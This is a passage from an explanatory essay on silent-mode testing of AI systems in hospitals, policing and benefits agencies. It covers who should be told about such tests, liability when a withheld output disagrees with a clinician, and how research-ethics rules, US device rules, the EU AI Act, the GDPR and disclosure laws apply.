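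The hospital should therefore replace names with codes and report results for the whole department. It should also promise not to use the log for discipline. Disciplinary use would also break the condition that the output has no effect on the people in the run. The hospital can't honestly make this promise absolute, because it has to protect a radiologist's patients if independent reviewers confirm that she is missing obvious cancers. The notice should state this exception so that nobody first learns of it at a disciplinary meeting.

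Blinded review of disputed cases is also in the staff's interest. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* shows how this can work on past cases. Ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits and marked the diagnoses and orders they disagreed with, without knowing whether these came from a model or the treating clinician. Blinding keeps reviewers from favoring the model because they assume it is right, or the radiologist because they are colleagues.

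A radiologist has an even stronger interest in knowing the run's purpose, because her employer may use the results to decide whether to keep her position. Employers routinely measure people's work without asking permission, and she can hardly object to every audit, but an audit normally checks whether she is doing her job well. If she knows that her position is at stake, she can retrain, negotiate, or point out what the log leaves out, such as the phone calls in which she warns a family doctor about an odd result. Employment law may give her further rights.

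She also has an interest in the machine's failure. She might dispute every case in which it beat her, or exaggerate her unscored duties. The hospital can limit this with blinded reviewers and a standard fixed in advance. It needs the same precautions against a board that hopes to save money.

### Who is responsible when the log disagrees

Suppose a radiologist reports a clear scan, the silent program flags a brain bleed, and the patient dies. The log now contains what looks like proof that somebody could have known about the bleed.

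Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that, under English law, the doctor remains the accountable decision-maker and a machine's better average results don't by themselves oblige her to follow it. She is judged on whether she acted reasonably on what she could understand and use at the time. Berz is writing about systems that doctors can use, but the reasoning applies even more clearly to an output the doctor could not see.

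Juries may be less careful about the distinction. In an experiment published in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* describe the design. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about an AI.

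| What participants learned about the AI | Found the radiologist liable for the brain bleed | Found the radiologist liable for the lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the case involved no AI | 56% | About 65% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50% | About 65% |
| It also missed the abnormality, and only 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| It found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

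When participants were given no error rate, the share who blamed the radiologist was 23 percentage points higher if the AI had found the brain bleed than if it had missed it. A fifth group learned that the AI had found the abnormality but that half of its positive results were wrong, which made them more lenient towards the radiologist. Bernstein thinks many people assume AI is always right. The participants read a short description with much less information than a real jury would have, so the size of the effect in court could be quite different.

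In the worst condition, the radiologist had the AI's output but ignored it and reported that nothing was wrong. In a silent run, the radiologist never sees the output and so can't accept or reject it, which makes her most like the radiologist who worked without AI. A follow-up experiment suggests that jurors care about how a radiologist used the AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when she had also read it before seeing the AI's result.

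Neither experiment included a withheld output, and a juror who sees the flag in a log may still blame the radiologist in hindsight. The hospital can reduce this risk by recording the program's error rates and who opened its outputs. A lawyer could have used any false alarm from the first Toronto kidney run to suggest that a surgeon had missed something, and only the complete figures would show how little the alarm meant.

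It is harder to say what the hospital should have done, because it had the flag and the radiologist didn't. If it had no plan to review urgent flags, the managers who designed the run bear much of the responsibility. Deleting the log would not help them, since Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information under its control. Hiding the program from staff makes this worse for the radiologist, who may first hear about it from the patient's lawyer.

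### Police maps with a hidden author

In a silent run, people may not know that a machine is running alongside them, but they still make their own decisions. It is more serious when people act on a machine's output without knowing where it came from. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes trials in Los Angeles in which this happened, as well as silent tests there and in Kent, England.

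Each day, an algorithm and a crime analyst independently chose squares, 150 metres on each side, where they expected crime. They usually chose 20 squares for each 12-hour shift. The algorithm scored each square by combining its crime rate over the past year with a temporary increase after each new crime. In the Kent silent test, officers received neither set of squares. In Los Angeles, officers received one of the two sets each day, chosen at random, and patrolled its squares when they had time. The silent figures for Los Angeles come from the set they did not receive.

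| Area | How the police used the map | Crimes inside the algorithm's squares | Crimes inside the analyst's squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | Silent | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | Silent | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | Silent | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | Live | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Foothill, Los Angeles | Live | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| North Hollywood, Los Angeles | Live | 3.4% | 1.6% |

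An error record can expose somebody even when it contains no name. In Kent, a single analyst provided the whole human baseline, spending three to four hours a day on the task, so colleagues could easily have identified this person in the published results. Those results show that the algorithm clearly predicted better, and that the analyst's squares in Sevenoaks did not significantly outperform a simple map of the previous three days' crimes.

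The evidence that the algorithm reduced crime is much weaker. Using data from 510 days in Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues estimated that 1,000 minutes of patrol in the algorithm's squares was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes, a statistically significant result. The same amount of patrol in the analysts' squares was associated with 0.47 fewer crimes, which was not significant. They concluded that the algorithm's maps cut crime by 7.4% at typical patrol levels. But the difference between the two estimates is 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.67, so it could easily be due to chance. Officers also had more time for these patrols on quiet days, so low crime may have led to more patrols, rather than more patrols reducing crime. In Foothill, the police recorded 346 crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's maps and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. Five of the seven researchers were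 founders or board members of PredPol, which sells such predictions.

The two kinds of map looked identical. According to Mohler and colleagues, commanders, supervisors and officers were "not aware of the distinction between treatment and control mission maps". This could mean that the officers had never heard of the algorithm, or only that they couldn't tell which map was which. The article doesn't say what anyone told them about who made the maps, and it doesn't mention consent or an explanation afterwards.

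There was a good scientific reason to hide the source of each map. An officer who distrusted software might have spent less time in its squares, and the trial would then have measured her distrust. Officers in Southwest spent almost the same time in both kinds of square. But the trial was concealed live use, because the output decided where police went and therefore which residents were more likely to meet them, so the usual defence of a silent run, that it changes nobody's treatment, did not apply.

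Concealed live use needs a justification closer to that of a blinded drug trial. There should be earlier evidence that the system is at least as good as current practice, approval from people outside the project, and someone who knows which outputs come from the system and can stop the trial. The field trial in Foothill began six months before the first silent test reported in the article. Officers also need to be able to account for what they do. If a resident or a court asks an officer why she was patrolling a particular street, and she wrongly believes a colleague chose it, she may give a false answer in good faith.

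The police could have told officers that some maps came from an analyst and others from an algorithm, without revealing which was which until the trial ended. *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* used a similar design with past scans. Senior radiologists received diagnostic material from either a junior colleague or an AI, and had to guess which before making their own diagnosis. They guessed correctly in 27% of cases, wrongly in 25%, and were unsure in the rest, so knowing that an AI was involved did not help them recognise its work.

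## What the law and research-ethics rules require

Very little law deals specifically with silent runs. The rules that apply cover medical research, medical devices, personal data and AI systems that make decisions, and they often fit poorly when a system's outputs don't affect decisions. Which rules apply depends first on how the organisation classifies the run.

### Research or service evaluation

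A silent-mode run counts as research if it aims to produce knowledge that other people can use, and an ethics committee then usually reviews it. If the run is a service evaluation instead, the organisation's own managers can approve it. Separate product rules can apply to either kind of run, for instance when the system is a medical device.

The Manchester X-ray run counted as a service evaluation largely because it was silent. Bramley and colleagues explain that shadow mode left existing workflows unchanged, so the hospital trusts' own governance teams could approve the work. The organisers registered it as such with the region's Cancer Research Data Oversight Group.

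To choose the findings that would move an X-ray up the queue, the team compared how often each one appeared in the new X-rays and in older ones from patients with confirmed lung cancer. The 18 high-priority findings that were more than five times as common in the cancer group would alone have moved 10.8% of the new X-rays up the queue and caught 90.8% of the cancers. The 32 findings that clinicians chose would have moved 21.6% up the queue, and all 41 high-priority findings would have moved 37.9%. The cancer group included only patients whose original report mentioned an abnormality, so the study can't show how the program handles cancers that radiologists overlook.

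There is a good case for approving such a run locally, because it changed nobody's care, the software already had its regulatory marks, and data-protection rules still applied. The results also went into the safety case for live use, so the run probably made the later launch safer. A full ethics review might have delayed that work without protecting anyone.

The main objection to labelling a project "quality improvement" is that the label removes outside review, and the people who choose it often want the project to go ahead. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes an American pilot of software that drafts clinical notes. A team of lawyers, senior physicians and other health-system leaders considered the pilot quality improvement and did not seek ethics review. Their classification may well have been right, but nobody outside the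 organisation checked it.

The Manchester paper lists affiliations with Annalise.ai, which supplied the program, and Sectra, whose platform ran it. Annalise.ai also helped sort the findings into their initial priority groups. An independent committee could have asked what would happen to patients whose cancers only the program had noticed. Bramley and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent false alarms may have been undiagnosed cancers, but the team had anonymised the results, so nobody could trace those patients.

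The study's aim is also open to debate. Bramley and colleagues present their method as a possible blueprint for other hospitals, and they gave versions of their calculation tool to two suppliers in a £21 million national programme. That looks like producing knowledge for others to use. But they describe their performance figures as calibration for local use, not independent validation, and publishing an evaluation doesn't turn it into research. Both "research" and "evaluation" seem defensible labels, so organisers can influence whether a run gets an ethics review by how they describe its aim.

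An organisation can still notify people about a project that doesn't need review by an ethics committee. The Health Research Authority, which oversees research in Britain's National Health Service, confirmed that a clinical audit of an AI therapy tool needed no extra ethics approval. According to *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, the patients chose whether to use the tool and agreed to the use of their anonymised data. *Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals* describes a service-improvement project without AI in which staff and patients received an information sheet and could opt out. A hospital could do the same for a silent run.

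### Waiving consent in the United States

American ethics rules can apply even if no researcher meets a patient. According to a presentation from UT Southwestern (2024), researchers need a committee's review when they use, analyse or generate identifiable information. A silent run generates a new score for each person, so a run that counts as research will usually need review. Rahimzadeh and colleagues list five criteria that a federally funded study must meet before a committee can waive consent.

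The research must involve no more than minimal risk. A silent run will normally meet this requirement because nobody acts on its output, but the committee should ask about leaks and urgent flags. Four Korean hospitals waived consent for a trial in which clinicians do see an AI's warnings of cardiac arrest. Its protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, argues that the risk is minimal because clinicians need not follow the warnings. A silent version of the same system would meet the requirement more easily.

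The research must also be impracticable without the waiver, which is the hardest criterion for many silent runs to meet. Inconvenience alone should not be enough. The case for a waiver is strong when a study uses thousands of X-rays, because seeking consent would take a lot of staff time and refusals would distort the results. The Korean protocol gives similar reasons. The case is weak for a study of 60 outpatients who each spend half an hour with a research nurse, since the nurse could ask for their consent.

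If the team uses identifiable records, it must show that the study could not practicably be done without them. Most silent runs need identities for a while, to match predictions with later outcomes or to find a patient whose scan needs urgent review, but few need names in the final analysis. The committee can therefore let the team link records to identities but require it to replace names with codes as soon as possible.

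The waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare. A hospital that processes scans on its own computers can probably meet this condition. It is harder to meet if a supplier keeps the scans for other products, unless patients can opt out.

Finally, the team must give people further information after they have taken part, whenever appropriate. This is the only one of the five criteria about disclosure, and it leaves the committee a lot of discretion. For a silent run, a committee could require a public summary of the results instead of individual letters.

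A company that pays for its own test of a lending model usually falls outside these rules. Federal rules also exempt some government-supported studies of public benefit programmes from the usual requirements for review and claimants' consent. The responsible agency must still list such a study publicly before it begins.

### When a silent tool is an investigational device

Separate American rules apply if the software is a medical device. According to guidance from the NIH, some decision-support software is exempt if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Software that analyses medical images generally counts as a device. Hiding its output doesn't change this, because classification depends on what the software is intended to do.

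Mass General Brigham's *Guidance for Deploying Medical Image-based Software*, a draft from a Boston hospital group, treats software as investigational when researchers study its safety or effectiveness, even if the FDA has already cleared it. Such a study normally needs an investigational device exemption, which allows researchers to use the device in a clinical study. Diagnostic software can avoid this requirement if it meets labelling rules and four further conditions:

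- The test is noninvasive.
- It needs no invasive sampling that carries significant risk.
- It does not put energy into the body.
- Nobody uses its result for a diagnosis without confirmation by an established method.

Mass General Brigham lists shadow mode as one way to meet the last condition, since doctors make every diagnosis in the usual way. But this only exempts the hospital from applying to the FDA. The ethics committee must still approve the study, and according to training slides from the University of Kentucky, the FDA's rules on informed consent still apply. Since January 2024, those rules have allowed committees to waive consent for minimal-risk studies under criteria much like the five above.

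A tool that recommends treatment doesn't fit the diagnostic exemption, so the committee must judge whether the study poses a significant risk. It will probably decide that a fully silent run does not, and the study can then go ahead under lighter rules without an application to the FDA.

Ethics committees have started to organise these decisions by stage. In *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) divide projects into three stages: training a system, testing outputs that nobody uses, and using the outputs in real decisions. They report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted the framework. At the testing stage, the committee decides whether a clinical tool counts as a medical device and checks how the team will look for bias. Longo and colleagues place shadow mode at this stage and say it typically qualifies for expedited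 review, which does not require a meeting of the full committee.

The framework doesn't fit silent runs perfectly, because Eto and colleagues say that clinical tools at the testing stage should be separate from live patient data, which a silent run needs. They also allow testing alongside normal care if it doesn't influence that care, so Longo and colleagues' reading is reasonable. But a committee that took the statement about live data literally could still refuse to connect a silent system to the hospital's records.

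Outside medicine, Eto and colleagues replace the device question with whether the system influences decisions about people's rights, opportunities or access to services. A benefits tool running silently does not influence these decisions, so it would need the stricter review meant for real-world use only once caseworkers began to act on its scores.

### Real-world testing under the European AI Act

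The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. The EU amended it in July 2026, and the revised rules on testing have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

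Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets the conditions for testing high-risk AI systems in the real world before their release. It originally covered the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to extend Article 60 to AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices. Existing rules on testing those products still apply, so a medical tool may need to satisfy both sets of rules.

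The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes these conditions:

- The developer submits a testing plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out.
- The developer registers the test.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months, with a possible extension of six more.
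- People can reverse or disregard the system's output.
- The people who are "subjects" of the test give informed consent.

Under Article 61, the developer must tell subjects about the test's nature, aims and expected length, and about their right to refuse or withdraw without giving a reason. The developer must also tell them how to ask for an output to be reversed. Subjects who withdraw can ask for their data to be permanently deleted. These rules contain no general waiver for low-risk studies like the American one. New Zealand's plan to score newborns for two years would also have exceeded the time limit.

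The only exception to consent is for law enforcement. The police can test a system without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, neither the test nor its outcome harms the subjects, and the developer deletes their data afterwards. A silent run fits these conditions well, but a hospital can't use the exception and would have to ask every subject for consent, however little the test affected them.

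Only the authorities and the European Commission can see the registration entries for real-world tests, unless the developer agrees to publish them, so registering a test doesn't amount to public notice.

### Whether withheld outputs count

It is unsettled whether these articles cover a silent run. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory, to gather data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It defines a subject as a person who "participates in testing in real-world conditions".

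On one reading, a silent run falls outside the definition. An X-ray program meant to reorder a queue isn't serving that purpose while its output is only logged. A patient who doesn't know about the test hardly seems to be participating in it, and since the output isn't used in her care, there is nothing to reverse. If so, a silent run before release is ordinary testing, which Article 2(8) exempts from the Act.

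The other reading is that the run is covered because it uses real people's cases outside a laboratory. Nothing in the definition requires the output to affect anyone. The law-enforcement exception supports this reading, because it treats people as subjects even when a test has no negative effect on them. The wording seems to favour this reading slightly, but hospitals would then face the heavy burden of getting consent for every scan in a run like Manchester's. The Commission can specify the details of testing plans, and its rules could clarify the position.

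If a silent run is covered, it is also unclear who the subjects are. The patient is the obvious candidate because the system processes her scan, but the radiologist also takes part if the team compares the system's decisions with hers. If the radiologist is a subject, the developer must explain the test's aims to her and get her consent, which would rule out testing her work without her knowledge.

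Article 60 applies only before a system goes on the market or into service, so a hospital that silently tests a product already on sale in the EU doesn't need consent under this article. The distinction makes some sense, because a product on sale should already have passed safety checks. But for a patient who cares about her data, tests before and after a product goes on sale may be much the same.

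The Act's main duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until then, a developer could face stricter consent rules under the Act for testing a benefits tool than for putting it into live use. Some developers may therefore skip the test.

The Act's provision for regulatory sandboxes, which are testing schemes supervised by an authority, suits silent runs better. In a sandbox, a developer can reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the system serves an important public interest, such as detecting disease or improving public services, and anonymised or synthetic data would not be good enough. The developer must keep the data in an isolated environment, and the processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned. The authority publishes a short summary of the project, so this is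 close to a silent run with public notice instead of consent.

### Personal data and the people at work

Data-protection law is the most widely applicable reason to tell people in Europe about a silent run. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), of which the United Kingdom has kept its own version, applies to the processing of personal data whether or not anyone acts on the result. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, note that the GDPR's duties already apply to medical AI, while the AI Act's requirements for medical devices do not yet apply.

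An organisation needs a legal basis for processing personal data, but this doesn't have to be consent. A public hospital can often rely on its public task, together with a further ground for using health data. The organisation must still tell people what it uses their data for, and must normally tell them before using the data for a new purpose. Some research with data obtained from another organisation is exempt, for instance. A large silent-mode test on health records will usually need a written assessment of the risks to people's privacy.

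A hospital can easily satisfy this duty in a way that few people notice, such as by adding a sentence about testing software to a long privacy notice on its website. Anonymising the results, as the Manchester team did, reduces the risk during analysis, but the program has already processed each patient's scan by then.

A British case shows that using patient records only for safety testing does not excuse a failure to inform patients adequately. In 2017 the Information Commissioner found that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken data-protection law by giving the company DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records to test an app for detecting kidney injury. One failing was that the trust had not adequately informed the patients.

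The GDPR's protection against fully automated decisions doesn't help people in a silent run, because it covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and withheld outputs aren't used to decide anything. The protection becomes relevant when the organisation lets the system act alone.

In the United States, the requirements also depend on whether the run is classified as quality improvement or research. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, lets a hospital use patient records to assess and improve its own quality without asking each patient. Research with identifiable records generally needs the patient's permission or a waiver.

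Staff have data rights too. If a log records that a named radiologist missed a tumour, that entry is her personal data under the GDPR, and her employer should tell her about it. In the United States, a radiologist may be a human subject if researchers study her identifiable decisions, so the committee has to consider her consent as well as the patients'.

Article 26(7) of the AI Act will require employers to tell the staff concerned and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those staff at work. This duty starts on the same dates as the other high-risk duties. An employer could argue that a silent X-ray program is used on patients' scans and not on radiologists. That argument is weak if the employer also uses the program's log to assess the radiologists or to decide whether it still needs them.

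National employment law can go further. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say when an employer introduces technical systems that can monitor employees' performance. A silent run that compares named caseworkers with a machine could easily fall under that rule, even if the employer promises not to look at individual results.

### Disclosure laws and public registers

Some newer laws require organisations to tell people about AI, but most are written for AI that has some effect. Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, users of systems listed in Annex III will have to inform people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. A silent system does neither, so even after the article takes effect, the duty would not begin until live use.

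Italy's Law 132/2025 comes closer to covering a silent run because it gives patients a right to information about the use of AI in healthcare. "Use" could include running a program on a patient's scan without showing anyone the result, or it could mean only AI that supports the patient's care, which is the main subject of the surrounding provisions. Telling patients is the cautious course for an Italian hospital, and a short notice would take little effort.

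A Texas act in force since January 2026 requires healthcare providers to disclose AI used in relation to a service or treatment. That wording might cover a silent run, but what providers must disclose is that the person is interacting with an AI system, and a patient whose scan goes through a hidden program isn't interacting with it. A second Texas law requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. It probably doesn't apply to a silent run, because a radiologist who can't see the output isn't using it.

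The United Kingdom has a public register of algorithmic tools used by government. Central departments and some related public bodies must publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. A tool in a silent run doesn't influence decisions yet, so the department probably doesn't have to publish a record of it. This is less clear if the department calls the run a pilot, because the register also includes pilots. The department could choose to publish a record early, which would be an easy way to notify the public. Hospital trusts and local councils can use the same format but generally don't have to.

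### Two imagined tools

Suppose a hospital buys an X-ray program that is already on the market and runs it silently for three months. Suppose also that a public agency builds a model to judge who is eligible for housing benefit, and runs it silently on live claims before putting it into use. Both keep identifiable logs and withhold every output from staff. The table shows who would have to be told in each place.

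| Who | Hospital X-ray program | Housing-benefit model |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people in the EU | Notice under the GDPR. No consent under Article 61, because the product is already on sale. Italian law may also require notice about AI | Notice under the GDPR. Consent under Article 61 if the run counts as real-world testing, which is unsettled |
| Affected people in the UK | Notice under the UK GDPR. An ethics committee may require more if the run is research | Notice under the UK GDPR. No specific rule on silent AI tests |
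| Affected people in the US | Consent if the run is research, unless a committee waives it. Often no federal duty to tell them if it is quality improvement | Depends on funding and classification. Often no federal duty if the agency is only evaluating its own service |
| Decision-makers in the EU | Notice under the GDPR if the log identifies them. Article 26(7) may add a duty from August 2028, and national employment law may already do so | The same, except that Article 26(7) starts in December 2027 |
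| Decision-makers in the UK | Notice under the UK GDPR if the log identifies them | The same |
| Decision-makers in the US | Consent or a waiver if they are research subjects. Otherwise no general federal rule, though a union contract may require notice | The same |
| The general public | Usually no rule beyond published privacy information | No public entry in the EU's register of tests unless the developer agrees. A UK government record is probably not due until a pilot or live use. A US study that relies on the public-benefits exemption must appear on a public list |
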